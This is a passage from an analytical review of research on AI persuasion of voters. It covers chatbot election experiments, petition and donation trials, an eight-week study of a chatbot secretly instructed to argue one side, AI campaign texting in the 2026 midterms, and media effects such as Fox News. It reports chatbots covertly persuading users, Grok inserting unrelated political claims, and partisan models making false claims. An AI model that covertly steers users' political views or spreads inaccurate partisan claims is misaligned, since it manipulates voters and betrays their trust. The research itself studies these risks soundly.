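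The models had less success with turnout. Supporters rated their likelihood of voting about two points higher after talking to their own candidate's model than after talking to the rival's. At least half had already rated it at 100 per cent and could not go higher. Attempts to discourage opponents from voting had no significant effect.

### Canada, Poland and a ballot measure

The same method had a much larger effect in the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. The table compares people who talked to one candidate's model with people who talked to the other's, so each figure combines the effects of both models. In Canada, for example, the pro-Carney model moved preferences by 4.6 points and the pro-Poilievre model by 5.2.

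| Election | Participants | Gap in preference, in scale points | Gap in the share choosing each candidate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland, first round | 2,118 | 9.9 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |
| Poland, run-off | 2,118 | not asked | Trzaskowski 11.4, Nawrocki 13.3 |

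The Massachusetts experiment, run in the week before the November 2024 election, concerned a proposal to legalise some psychedelic drugs. Among 193 people without extreme views, those who talked to a model arguing for the proposal ended up 22.7 points more favourable than those who heard the case against it. The 99 strong opponents became 14.8 points more favourable than a control group after hearing the case for it, though the interval ran from 6.0 to 23.7. Strong supporters moved only 5.6 points against it.

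Lin and colleagues suggest that a few more facts made little difference because Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump and, to a lesser extent, Harris. Human campaigns also have larger effects when they concern ballot measures or less familiar candidates. AI seems to increase the size of the effects but still to be limited by what voters already know.

Researchers can't randomly assign how famous a candidate is, so other differences between the countries might explain the gap. American voters are strongly attached to their parties and have only two serious ones, whereas Canadians and Poles can switch from a third party to the candidate the AI supports. But when the researchers asked Poles to choose between just Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki, the two run-off candidates, the effects were at least as large as in the crowded first round. This is evidence against the number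 of parties being the main reason. Weaker party loyalty could still explain the gap, and it would lead to much the same forecast, that AI should have the most influence in primaries, local races and referendums.

### How much remained after a month

Lin and colleagues questioned the American participants again more than a month later, and 84 per cent responded. They report that about a third of the initial effect remained. They estimated this by using each person's change in preference during the conversation to predict that person's change between the start and the follow-up. Each point of change during the conversation went with 0.34 points of change by the follow-up.

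This method can count inconsistent answers as lasting persuasion. Suppose someone who would usually answer 60 happens to say 55 before the conversation, then 60 after it and 60 again a month later. The AI has had no effect, but the calculation shows five points of persuasion, all of which lasted. The researchers took the first answer into account, but that does not solve the problem. Their simulations of the method do not reveal it, because in them every change during the conversation is an effect of the AI.

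Comparing the randomly assigned groups at the follow-up avoids this difficulty. On that comparison, 26 per cent of the effect on preference remained, or about three-quarters of a point, which was too small to distinguish from zero in this sample. The share choosing Harris was still 3.0 points higher among people who had talked to the pro-Harris model (interval 0.4 to 5.5), but the share choosing Trump was almost identical in the two groups. Some persuasion may well have lasted, and the much larger contests with expert persuaders found a small effect on policy opinions five to ten months later. But for presidential candidates, the estimate that a third of the effect lasted is a rough guess.

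### Facts and falsehoods

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary by two referees of Lin and colleagues' paper, reports that Lin's team checked the conversations for 27 persuasive tactics. Supplying facts was among the best predictors of success. Emotional appeals, explicit calls to vote and attempts to answer objections in advance were less common and less persuasive.

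Such correlations could mislead, because a model may change its tactics when a listener seems receptive. Lin and colleagues therefore removed individual tactics in Canada and Poland. Forbidding the models to use facts and evidence cut the gap in preference from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada, and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. Without facts, the pro-Nawrocki model moved Nawrocki's supporters 3.3 points towards his rival. Forbidding the Polish models to tailor their arguments to the listener made no significant difference, and neither did removing all advice on how to persuade.

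The instruction not to use facts also barred the models from using rationality or critical thinking, and one referee called it "extremely lobotomizing". It may have made the models less persuasive by impairing their reasoning as well as by removing facts, so the experiment probably overstates how much facts alone contribute.

Many of the models' factual claims were wrong, and models arguing for right-wing candidates made more errors in all three countries. Lin and colleagues had a separate AI system with internet access rate the American messages for accuracy from 0 to 100. Their regression implies an average of about 88 for the pro-Harris model's first message and 53 for the pro-Trump model's. By the last message, the averages were about 92 and 83. The researchers found a similar imbalance when they had 12 other models write opening messages to 400 of the participants.

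The ratings seem fairly reliable. On 207 news articles, the rating system's scores correlated at 0.79 with the average score from three professional fact-checkers, whose own scores correlated with one another at only 0.62. A panel of Democrats and Republicans also agreed, on average, with all 80 ratings they reviewed. But the system sometimes marked down opinion as if it were error. It gave zero to both a passage praising Trump's integrity and one praising Harris's, partly because they were one-sided, so the scores reflect more than false statements.

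The pro-Trump model was less accurate than the pro-Harris model but no more persuasive; if anything, its effect was slightly smaller. These experiments did not deliberately vary accuracy, so they cannot show whether a more truthful pro-Trump model would have been more persuasive.

### AI against a campaign advertisement

Comparisons of Lin and colleagues' results with those of advertising rely on different participants in different years. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, by Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and Quan Le, includes a direct comparison of AI conversations and campaign videos. In August 2025 they asked Americans whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge local residents. Before answering, some watched a 30-to-60-second campaign video supporting the idea, some talked to one of four AI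 models, and some watched an unrelated video.

The campaign video raised the share of people supporting the policy by 13.5 percentage points. The AI conversations raised it by 20.3 points, and every model had a larger effect than the video. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, using an older model, found no significant difference between AI and human campaign material.

Their second comparison, on raising the minimum wage, provides weaker evidence. A technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page, so they borrowed an estimate from their earlier experiment, in which a similar advertisement had moved opinion by 9.7 points. Adjusting for differences between the two groups of participants reduced this estimate to 5.9 points. AI moved opinion by 13.6 points, which is 2.3 times the adjusted estimate and 1.4 times the unadjusted one.

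AI also took more of people's time. The models typically wrote 614 words per conversation, which takes about two and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute, not counting the participant's own typing. The immigration video had two-thirds of AI's effect in a minute or less. A campaign that could hold a voter's attention for only a minute might do better with the video.

In November 2025 Chen, Kalla and Le tested newer models on people who disagreed with the side the model argued. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the position of about 19 in 100 people, compared with 16 for GPT-5, 15 for Gemini 3 and 12 for Grok 4. All four were better at winning people over to the liberal side than the conservative side, but different people heard each side, so conservatives in the sample may simply have been easier to persuade.

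In these experiments, the advantage of factual arguments seems to depend on the model. Instructing Claude and Grok to rely on information made them more persuasive, but the same instruction cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. When GPT-5 could choose its own approach, it often urged people to take some action, such as calling their state representative, and conversations with these appeals showed the largest changes in opinion. Citing sources and numbers was not associated with larger changes. The appeals may not have caused the changes, since suggesting a call to a representative makes more sense once the other person has started to agree.

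Both issues were policies, and voters are easier to move on policies than on presidential candidates. No experiment described here has directly compared a frontier model with a candidate's advertisement in a general election.

### Signing petitions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. AI models tried to persuade participants to sign one of several real petitions, on causes such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty and a proportional voting system. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition. A control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic.

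Conversations with AI averaging seven minutes raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, people also gave the organisation an extra 4.9 per cent of a bonus payment, or about eight pence. In another test, people could raise money by clicking on the screen up to 100 times. The conversations added only about two clicks, and that result depended on a single petition. The effects were therefore clearest for actions that took little effort.

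Conversations that changed opinions more did not reliably produce more signatures. In the first experiment, the correlation between effects on support for the petition and effects on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions. In the second, it was 0.18 across eight persuasive strategies. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero.

These correlations are very imprecise because they are based on so few points. With 15 combinations, a correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The correlations are also calculated across techniques, so they do not show whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who signed.

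The results for particular strategies are better evidence of a gap between attitudes and action. Focusing on facts about the issue was one of the best ways to change opinions in both experiments, but in the second it was the worst of the eight strategies at winning signatures, adding 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how to act added 21.2 points, leading them through a series of small commitments added 20.6, and letting the model combine all the approaches added 23.7. The differences are modest, and even the least effective strategy worked well.

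Opinions also changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signatures came mainly from those who already did. This fits the distinction between persuasion and mobilisation, and suggests that AI's ability to change minds is a poor measure of its ability to get supporters to act. AI may be better at mobilising people than studies of opinion imply. But people signed moments after the conversation ended, with the website in front of them, whereas voters have to remember to vote days or weeks later, and often have to leave the house.

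### Raising money

The same research group's contest between AI and expert persuaders included a trial with real money. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 professional canvassers from Appco UK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 held separate text conversations with people who then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The researchers told the AI to explain what individual donations achieve.

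Compared with a control group, people who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average, and those who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The claim that AI was over three times as effective compares these two increases. AI did not collect three times as much money in total, because some people in the control group also gave. The ratio is uncertain, since the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference between AI and canvassers is more certain, at 14.7 pence, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1.

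About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the same people another £1 and the same choice. By then, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. This hardly matters for a charity that collects the money on the spot, but a campaign that needs people to act on polling day would have to time its conversations carefully or repeat them.

The canvassers had to type to strangers, which is not how they normally raise money. Also, few people oppose Save the Children, so the trial is better evidence about prompting generosity than about winning a political argument.

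### From survey answers to votes

All these participants were paid to take surveys and had agreed to talk with an AI. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for AI studies may be easier to persuade than those who don't. In Canada, they found larger effects among people who trusted AI more.

Nature Asia (2025) reports that participants in the election experiments also knew the AI would try to persuade them. This might have made them more resistant, so that the results understate the AI's effect. Some might instead have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, which would inflate the results. That second explanation is less convincing for the petitions and donations, because people gave their names or their own money and the models had not announced their purpose.

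Each voter in these conversations heard from only one side. If a voter had talked to both the pro-Harris and the pro-Trump model, the two effects might have largely cancelled out, though the second model could have had an advantage because the first one's effect would have had more time to fade.

None of these experiments used official records to check whether participants voted. Lin and colleagues told participants the purpose of the study before polling day, to avoid influencing the election, and relied on what people said they would do. American voter files show who voted, so a trial could check whether AI raises turnout, but it would have to be far larger than these experiments. If about 60 per cent of people would vote anyway, detecting a one-point increase with 80 per cent probability would take roughly 38,000 people in each group, although data on past voting would reduce that number.

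The ballot is secret, so official records cannot show whom an individual voted for. To measure the effect on vote choice without relying on what voters report, researchers would have to offer the AI conversations in randomly chosen precincts and compare the official results there with those in other precincts, as the 2012 French experiment did with canvassing.

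## Can AI persuasion reach voters in ordinary life?

If a campaign offered an AI conversation to every voter in a precinct, most of them would probably ignore it. Survey experiments avoid this problem by paying everyone to take part. In a real election, the effect of AI persuasion on the result is roughly the product of three numbers:

Overall effect = share of voters reached × average effect on those reached × share of the effect that lasts until they vote

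Suppose an AI reaches 10 per cent of voters and moves them by three points on average. If a third of that change lasts until polling day, the overall effect is 0.1 × 3 × 1/3 = 0.1 points. If forecasts are typically off by two points, that gain raises a side's chance of winning a race forecast as tied from 50 to 52 per cent.

The formula assumes that the voters the AI reaches are as easy to persuade as everyone else. If the AI mostly talks to people who follow politics closely and have already made up their minds, the true figure is lower.

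The December 2025 essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that reach usually matters more than persuasiveness because reach varies more. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. Hewitt and colleagues' tests fit this argument, since even the best of ten campaign advertisements would be less than twice as effective as a typical one.

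However, to get a hundred times as many viewers, a campaign has to pay for them or hope that people share its message. A campaign that already reaches half of all voters can also at most double its audience. The essay's argument is therefore most useful for judging which content is likely to have mattered. A campaign choosing between a better message and a larger audience also needs to know what each would cost.

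### The cost of a conversation

Political scientists often divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated what it would cost to get voters to both receive and accept a chatbot's message. They first ran two survey experiments on 10,417 people and found that the Claude models then available were about as persuasive as videos. In the experiment on lower tuition fees for illegal immigrants, the chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and five weeks later the increase was about five points.

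The researchers then looked for people willing to talk to a chatbot outside a survey. They spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to chat, and 55 people wrote at least one message. When they offered $1 for taking part, they got 102 such conversations for $264. They also calculated the cost per conversation on Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money. The table compares these methods with YouTube advertisements that viewers cannot skip.

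| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect, in points | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid volunteers from Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, paid volunteers from Meta | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The published version of the study, which appeared in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* in 2026, gives nearly the same range for chatbots, $48 to $75, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*

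Running the AI cost about five cents per conversation. Nearly all of the $3.68 was spent on finding people to talk to, so cheaper models would hardly reduce the total. The AI system in *AI 2027* could hold 38 million conversations a day, but its makers would still have to find that many people who wanted to talk.

The comparison with advertising depends heavily on how much of each effect carries over from a survey to real life. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the video's effect would remain in real YouTube advertising. The median answer was 14 per cent, but the researchers used the lowest answer, 1 per cent, because experts tend to overestimate persuasion. For the chatbot, they assumed that the whole effect would carry over. At the experts' median, persuading a voter by video would cost about $7, far less than by chatbot. If chatbot conversations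 had only half their survey effect in real life, persuading a voter with them would cost between $96 and $147.

These costs are for changing someone's mind about a policy, and it is harder to change their choice of candidate. In Lin and colleagues' American experiment, conversations with AI raised the share choosing the candidate it argued for by about two percentage points at most. If a third of that effect lasted, conversations at $3.68 each would cost about $550 per vote. In the studies of television advertising, a vote in a presidential race cost roughly $170 to $365, so chatbots would have no clear advantage there. Newer models may cost less per vote. In Chen, Kalla and Le's later test on immigration, AI had one and a half times the effect of a campaign video. If the effect on candidate choice grew by the same proportion, the cost per vote would fall from $550 to about $370.

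The number of people willing to talk to a chatbot also limits how many voters a campaign can pay to persuade. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, and a chatbot that talked to all of them would persuade about 5,500. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the paid invitation and 73 of them wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the invitation to 130 million adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 persuaded voters. A month of YouTube advertising would reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000.

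Chen and colleagues conclude that campaigns can expand ordinary advertising much more easily than chatbot conversations. Their own figures support this less clearly than they suggest, because the two methods persuade similar numbers of voters. For every 10,000 people who see an advertisement, the video persuades five and the invitation to chat persuades 4.4. A stronger reason to expect difficulty in expanding chatbot conversations is that the first people to accept an invitation are probably the keenest to talk. Transcripts suggested that even they were less willing to engage than the survey participants whose results were used in the calculation.

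### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

An AI company would not have to recruit anyone, because people already use its chatbot for other things. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects, and users noticed at once. A company that wanted to influence opinion could be subtler by having its chatbot bring up an argument only when it was relevant to the conversation.

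Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested whether AI persuasion can reach voters in ordinary life in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, published in November 2026. They built their own chatbot service, with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, and emailed invitations to almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. About 4,400 enrolled. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the service before the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

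One group of 1,422 people used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It could raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally. Another 1,106 people used an ordinary version. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary version, but in the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly challenged their view. During the eight weeks, the researchers paid people $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

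The researchers chose basic income because they expected it to be an easy case. Few Americans have firm views on it, politicians of both parties have endorsed similar ideas, and it is relevant to everyday conversations about jobs and money.

| Measure | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 (interval 0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
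| Change in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (17 to 25) |
| Increase in ratings of the chatbot as biased, in standard deviations | 0.12 | 1.28 |
| Increase in ratings of the chatbot as trying to persuade, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

The covert effect was barely statistically significant in a test for change in one direction only. None of the seven weekly surveys during the experiment showed any effect.

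Many people in the covert group never encountered the argument. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of them. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. This nearly doubled the share who had seen a mention, but 40 per cent still finished the study without one. Over the whole period, the chatbot raised the subject in about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations.

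Low exposure explains only part of the weak result. Assignment to the covert group raised the share of people who heard the assigned argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that increase gives an effect of 0.068 standard deviations on those who heard it, still less than a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. So low exposure reduced the effect by a factor of about two, and the weakness of the message reduced it by a further factor of about five.

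The message was weak partly because it was short. A typical covert conversation had 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in a typical open one. Its effect had also had more time to fade. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, about three times the average. But these people may have differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that the effect fades quickly.

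Velez and colleagues also checked whether hearing the argument more often made it more effective. They used conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings each person would give the chatbot. The third of participants with the most predicted openings later heard the argument in an average of 1.87 conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. However, if each extra conversation had added as much as the average one, the groups would have differed by only about 0.03 standard deviations, which the experiment could easily have missed.

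Two further experiments suggest that the models could persuade people who discussed an issue with them. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had secretly instructed either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later. In a separate test on Prolific, single conversations challenging people's views on basic income moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with one of the service's two models and 0.82 with the other.

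The effects among Prolific participants were considerably larger than the 0.36 found among the registered voters. The settings differed, so the comparison is imperfect, but it fits the suspicion that people who regularly take surveys are easier to persuade than other voters.

Even the restrained version of covert persuasion had a drawback for a company that might use it. People in the covert group rated the service as more biased than the control group did, and they were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences were about 0.13 points on a five-point scale, so most users would probably not have left because of them. The covert group trusted the service as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages.

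### How far the covert result applies

Velez and colleagues expect a smaller effect on a polarised issue or in a prominent election, because people's views would be firmer. The experiment did not involve a candidate. The payments led participants to talk to the chatbot more than they otherwise might have, and the researchers had added features that steered them towards economics.

On the other hand, a determined company could train the model to be more persuasive, whereas the researchers only changed its instructions. It could also have the chatbot draw on biased sources, or argue more often and at greater length. Its users might have relied on the chatbot for years, compared with four weeks in the experiment. The participants had also agreed to a study that might expose them to persuasive information, which may have made them more wary. The researchers cancelled a planned second survey four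 weeks later because the first effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of either effect lasted.

A more aggressive campaign would be easier to catch. Outsiders could regularly ask a chatbot the same questions and look for a sudden change in its answers. If a company tried to push users left or right overall, rather than on a single issue, the chatbot's answers would change on many topics. Aggressive persuasion would also make the chatbot less pleasant to use. When the researchers generated openly persuasive replies to the same opening messages, a model trained to predict people's preferences rated the covert reply higher in two-thirds of cases.

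The result still leaves some reason for concern. About half of American adults use AI chatbots, according to a Pew Research Center survey. If one company served all of them and covertly moved their votes by one percentage point, the overall effect would be half a point, enough to raise the chance of winning a tied race from 50 to 60 per cent. One point is a generous assumption, since the estimate is for basic income rather than votes and could easily be zero.

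### Campaign texts in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns in the 2026 midterms openly used persuasive AI, mostly by text message. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes how this usually works. A person writes and sends the first message, and an AI takes over if the voter replies. The AI answers questions in the candidate's voice and records what the voter cares about, which the campaign can use in later messages.

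CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that AI texting systems can hold thousands of conversations a day. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for the House in a strongly Republican part of West Virginia, used one. He described himself as "personally pretty against AI" but wanted voters to feel heard.

It is unclear how many campaigns did this, partly because clients preferred not to talk about it. The chief executive of Convos, which sells AI texting, told NPR in July that the company had worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and was about halfway to its 2026 target of more than 100. Republicans seem to have adopted the technology faster than Democrats.

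Another firm, Vector Political, said it had sent 2.5 million texts by July and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts. It reported a reply rate of 5 to 10 per cent and said 10 to 20 per cent of those who replied exchanged ten or more texts. If both figures are right, 0.5 to 2 per cent of the people it contacted exchanged that many texts. These figures come from a company that sells the service, and they don't measure whether the conversations changed votes.

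Even at face value, the numbers are small. If 30,000 conversations each moved a voter by three points on average and a third of the change lasted, the conversations would gain about 300 votes, spread across all the firm's clients. If 1 per cent of an electorate had such a conversation, the lasting effect across the whole electorate would be 0.01 points.

Nobody seems to have published an independent estimate of how AI texting affected votes or turnout in the midterms. The effect would be very hard to measure by comparing people who received a text with people who didn't. If only one recipient in 100 has a conversation, a five-point rise in turnout among those who do would raise turnout among all recipients by 0.05 points. Detecting that would take about 15 million people in each group.

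A firm could run a much smaller trial by randomly assigning voters only after they replied. Some would talk to the campaign's AI and others to an AI that discussed something unrelated, similar to Working America's placebo script. About 1,500 people in each group would be enough to detect a five-point rise in turnout using official records. Vector Political says it held more than ten times that many conversations in half a year, so a lack of voters need not prevent such a trial.

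Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which sells ordinary campaign texting to progressive groups, told NPR that the risks of AI outweigh the benefits, because a chatbot may give false information or users may trick it into writing something offensive in the candidate's name. His firm competes with the AI vendors, so his opinion isn't neutral either. A more basic problem is that many voters already receive more political texts than they want. One woman in Cleveland said she sometimes got five a day and that they made her "super, super annoyed". As more campaigns use AI, each may get fewer replies.

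### Voters who ask for advice

Some voters started conversations with AI themselves. In June's open primary for mayor of Los Angeles, a liberal Democrat asked Claude how to help keep the Republican, Spencer Pratt, out of the top two. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than the council member Nithya Raman. Bass and Raman, both Democrats, advanced to the general election.

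NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes how Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. The chatbot responded that it shouldn't tell him how to vote, but offered to compare the candidates by criteria he chose. Johnson called it "a people pleaser". Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, warned that a chatbot may select information that supports a voter's existing preference. That would make the voter more confident without changing the vote, much as Klapper thought the mass media did.

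Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in late September. About 5.75 per cent touched on politics, public policy or social issues, but only 0.51 per cent were specifically about elections or voting. In about 0.01 per cent, or roughly 25 conversations, people asked for advice on whom or what to vote for.

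During the eight weeks, about 0.7 per cent of conversations on the chatbot service that Velez and colleagues built were about the midterms. The two figures are similar even though the services and counting methods differed.

But a small share of conversations can involve a much larger share of people. If someone has 50 conversations a month and each has a 0.51 per cent chance of being about an election, the chance that at least one will be is about 23 per cent. The actual share of people is probably lower, because a few politically interested people likely account for many of these conversations.

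Interest in politics also rises as an election approaches. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* compared eight states that held primaries in May 2026 with 22 that voted later. It estimates that a primary raised the share of Claude conversations about politics by about 20 per cent. Only 3 per cent of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

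The increase in November was far larger. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day more than 5 per cent of American conversations were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the September share. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. People were much more likely to ask for help choosing in judicial races, ballot measures and other less prominent contests.

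The exposure calculation also depends on timing and the type of contest. Someone who asks an assistant on Election Day votes within hours, so the effect has almost no time to fade. Persuasion has generally worked best when voters know nothing about the candidates, which may be the case in a judicial race. If 5 per cent of voters in such a race asked an assistant that favoured one candidate, and it moved them by ten points, the overall effect would be half a point. That is five times the effect in the opening example, even though half as many people were reached.

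Opinions differ on whether people who ask chatbots about politics are easy to persuade. Velez and colleagues think these people are probably the most politically engaged, whose views are hardest to change. A reader of the Free Systems analysis suggested instead that people ask about things they are unsure of, so they may give the answer more weight. Both could be right, since someone who follows national politics closely may have no opinion on a county judge.

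Chatbots can also influence votes by accident. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported the day before the election that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. An error about a polling place could keep someone from voting without changing their opinion. Random errors of this kind would mostly cancel out between the parties, but a consistent tilt in recommendations would favor one party.

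### Bias, warnings and rival messages

Wider reliance on assistants would increase exposure to AI persuasion, but people may also become more resistant to it, as two 2026 studies cited by Velez and colleagues suggest. Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison found that language models are less persuasive when people perceive them as politically biased. Reed Orchinik and David Rand found that a brief lesson in AI literacy helps protect people against political persuasion by AI.

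People can still be persuaded by a conversation they consider biased. Participants who had the open conversation about basic income rated it as far more biased than a neutral chat, yet it changed their views about ten times as much as the covert arguments did. Their views might have changed more if they had thought it fair.

Telling people only that they are talking to an AI may do even less. In the first of Chen and colleagues' experiments, the chatbot told some participants that it was an AI and others that it was human, and the study detected no difference in how much it persuaded them. California and North Dakota require campaigns to disclose in the first message that a voter is talking to a virtual assistant. That rule may reduce the number of people who reply, but on this evidence it would not make the conversations much less persuasive. A warning that the assistant was working for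 one side might do more, because voters would also know the motive behind the messages.

If both campaigns' AI texts reach the same people, the rival messages could reduce the effect more than warnings do. Rival messages are less likely to offset the influence of a general-purpose assistant. A voter who asks one about a judicial race an hour before the polls close may consult no other source.

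## Does skill count for more outside general-election campaigning?

Voters choose to consult chatbots, so the companies that run them already have an audience, while campaigns must pay to reach one. Owners of television channels and social media platforms have had such voluntary audiences for years. Research on them helps test whether minimal effects apply to politics as a whole, as does research on candidates, lobbyists, the people who draw electoral districts, and national leaders.

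In all these areas some people achieve far more than others, and ability is only one possible reason. Luck is another, and so is position, meaning an office, a channel or a legal power that would bring results to almost anyone who held it. The best way to tell which reason applies is to see what happens when somebody else takes over the position, or when the person loses it.

### Television channels

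Fox News, a conservative cable channel, began broadcasting in October 1996. By the November 2000 presidential election, cable companies in about a fifth of American towns carried it. Among towns with similar populations and cable service, which ones got Fox early seems to have been close to accidental. *The Fox News effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) compared election results in 9,256 towns and found that the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more where Fox was available.

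That is about as much as a presidential candidate gains by going from far behind to far ahead in television advertising. It would also have been enough to decide the 2000 election, in which George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes out of nearly six million. If only one Florida voter in twenty lived in a town with Fox, a gain of 0.4 points there would have moved the state's margin by about 2,400 votes.

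DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that Fox convinced between 3 and 28 per cent of its viewers to vote Republican. The range is wide because it depends on who counts as a viewer. If fewer people watched, Fox must have convinced a larger share of them to produce the same result. Some of the Republican gain came from turnout, which rose most in Democratic areas, probably because the channel brought out conservatives who had not been voting.

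Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, used another source of chance variation, the channel's number on the cable box. People watch a channel more when its number is low, and the numbers vary from place to place for reasons that have little to do with local politics. As a check, the researchers looked at local households with satellite television, which numbers its channels differently. These households did not watch more Fox where its cable number was low, so those areas did not simply have more Fox enthusiasts. Among people who watched Fox for an extra 2.5 minutes a week because of its low number, the Republican vote share rose by 0.3 points.

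Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model of how people choose news and how the news changes their views. In the model, Fox added nearly four points to Bush's vote share in 2004 and more than six to John McCain's in 2008, according to the Niskanen Center's interview with Martin. Yurukoglu told the American Economic Association that these effects were larger than he and Martin had expected.

The 0.3-point estimate is more reliable than the six-point one. If each extra minute has the same effect, a six-point effect would require the average voter to watch about 50 minutes of Fox a week. That average is possible if a minority watches for many hours, but the six-point estimate also depends on what those people would have watched instead, which nobody observed.

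A channel number is literally a position. The programmes are the same on channel 25 as on channel 65, so better presenters or cleverer arguments cannot explain the extra votes. Skill may well have helped build an audience that rival channels failed to build, but neither study measures it.

Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, tried to change what Fox's audience watched. According to the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR, 2022), they recruited roughly 800 regular viewers, who reported watching an average of 14 hours of Fox a week. About 92 per cent called themselves Republicans. In September 2020 the researchers paid more than 300 of these viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN instead and quizzed them on what they had seen. This group watched nearly six hours of CNN a week.

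These were committed partisans two months before a presidential election, and canvassers hardly ever move such voters. Yet they learned facts that Fox had not covered, and their opinions became more moderate. For example, they became about seven points more likely to support voting by mail. Broockman and Kalla attributed much of this to which facts the channels chose to report, an effect similar to the agenda setting that McCombs and Shaw described.

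The CNN group watched about 24 hours of CNN over the month, whereas a canvasser's visit lasts a few minutes. Getting them to watch that much cost about $90 a week per person. Fox's viewers watch Fox for more than twice as many hours, and Fox earns money from their viewing. Broockman told PolitiFact that part of partisan media's power is that its consumers don't want to watch anything else.

### Social media feeds

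The owner of a social media feed chooses which of other people's posts users see. Most platforms rank posts with an algorithm that predicts what each user will find engaging. During the 2020 election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological feed for some users. The switch did not detectably change those users' political attitudes.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) suspected that switching an algorithm off is the wrong way to test its effects. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. Without needing the company's cooperation, the researchers paid 4,965 American users to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter had already been using the chronological feed, so the experiment could measure the effect of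 switching the algorithm on as well as off.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| All attitudes to policies and current news, in standard deviations towards conservative views | 0.12 (interval 0.04 to 0.21) | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Rating the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, in percentage points | 5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 (not significant) |
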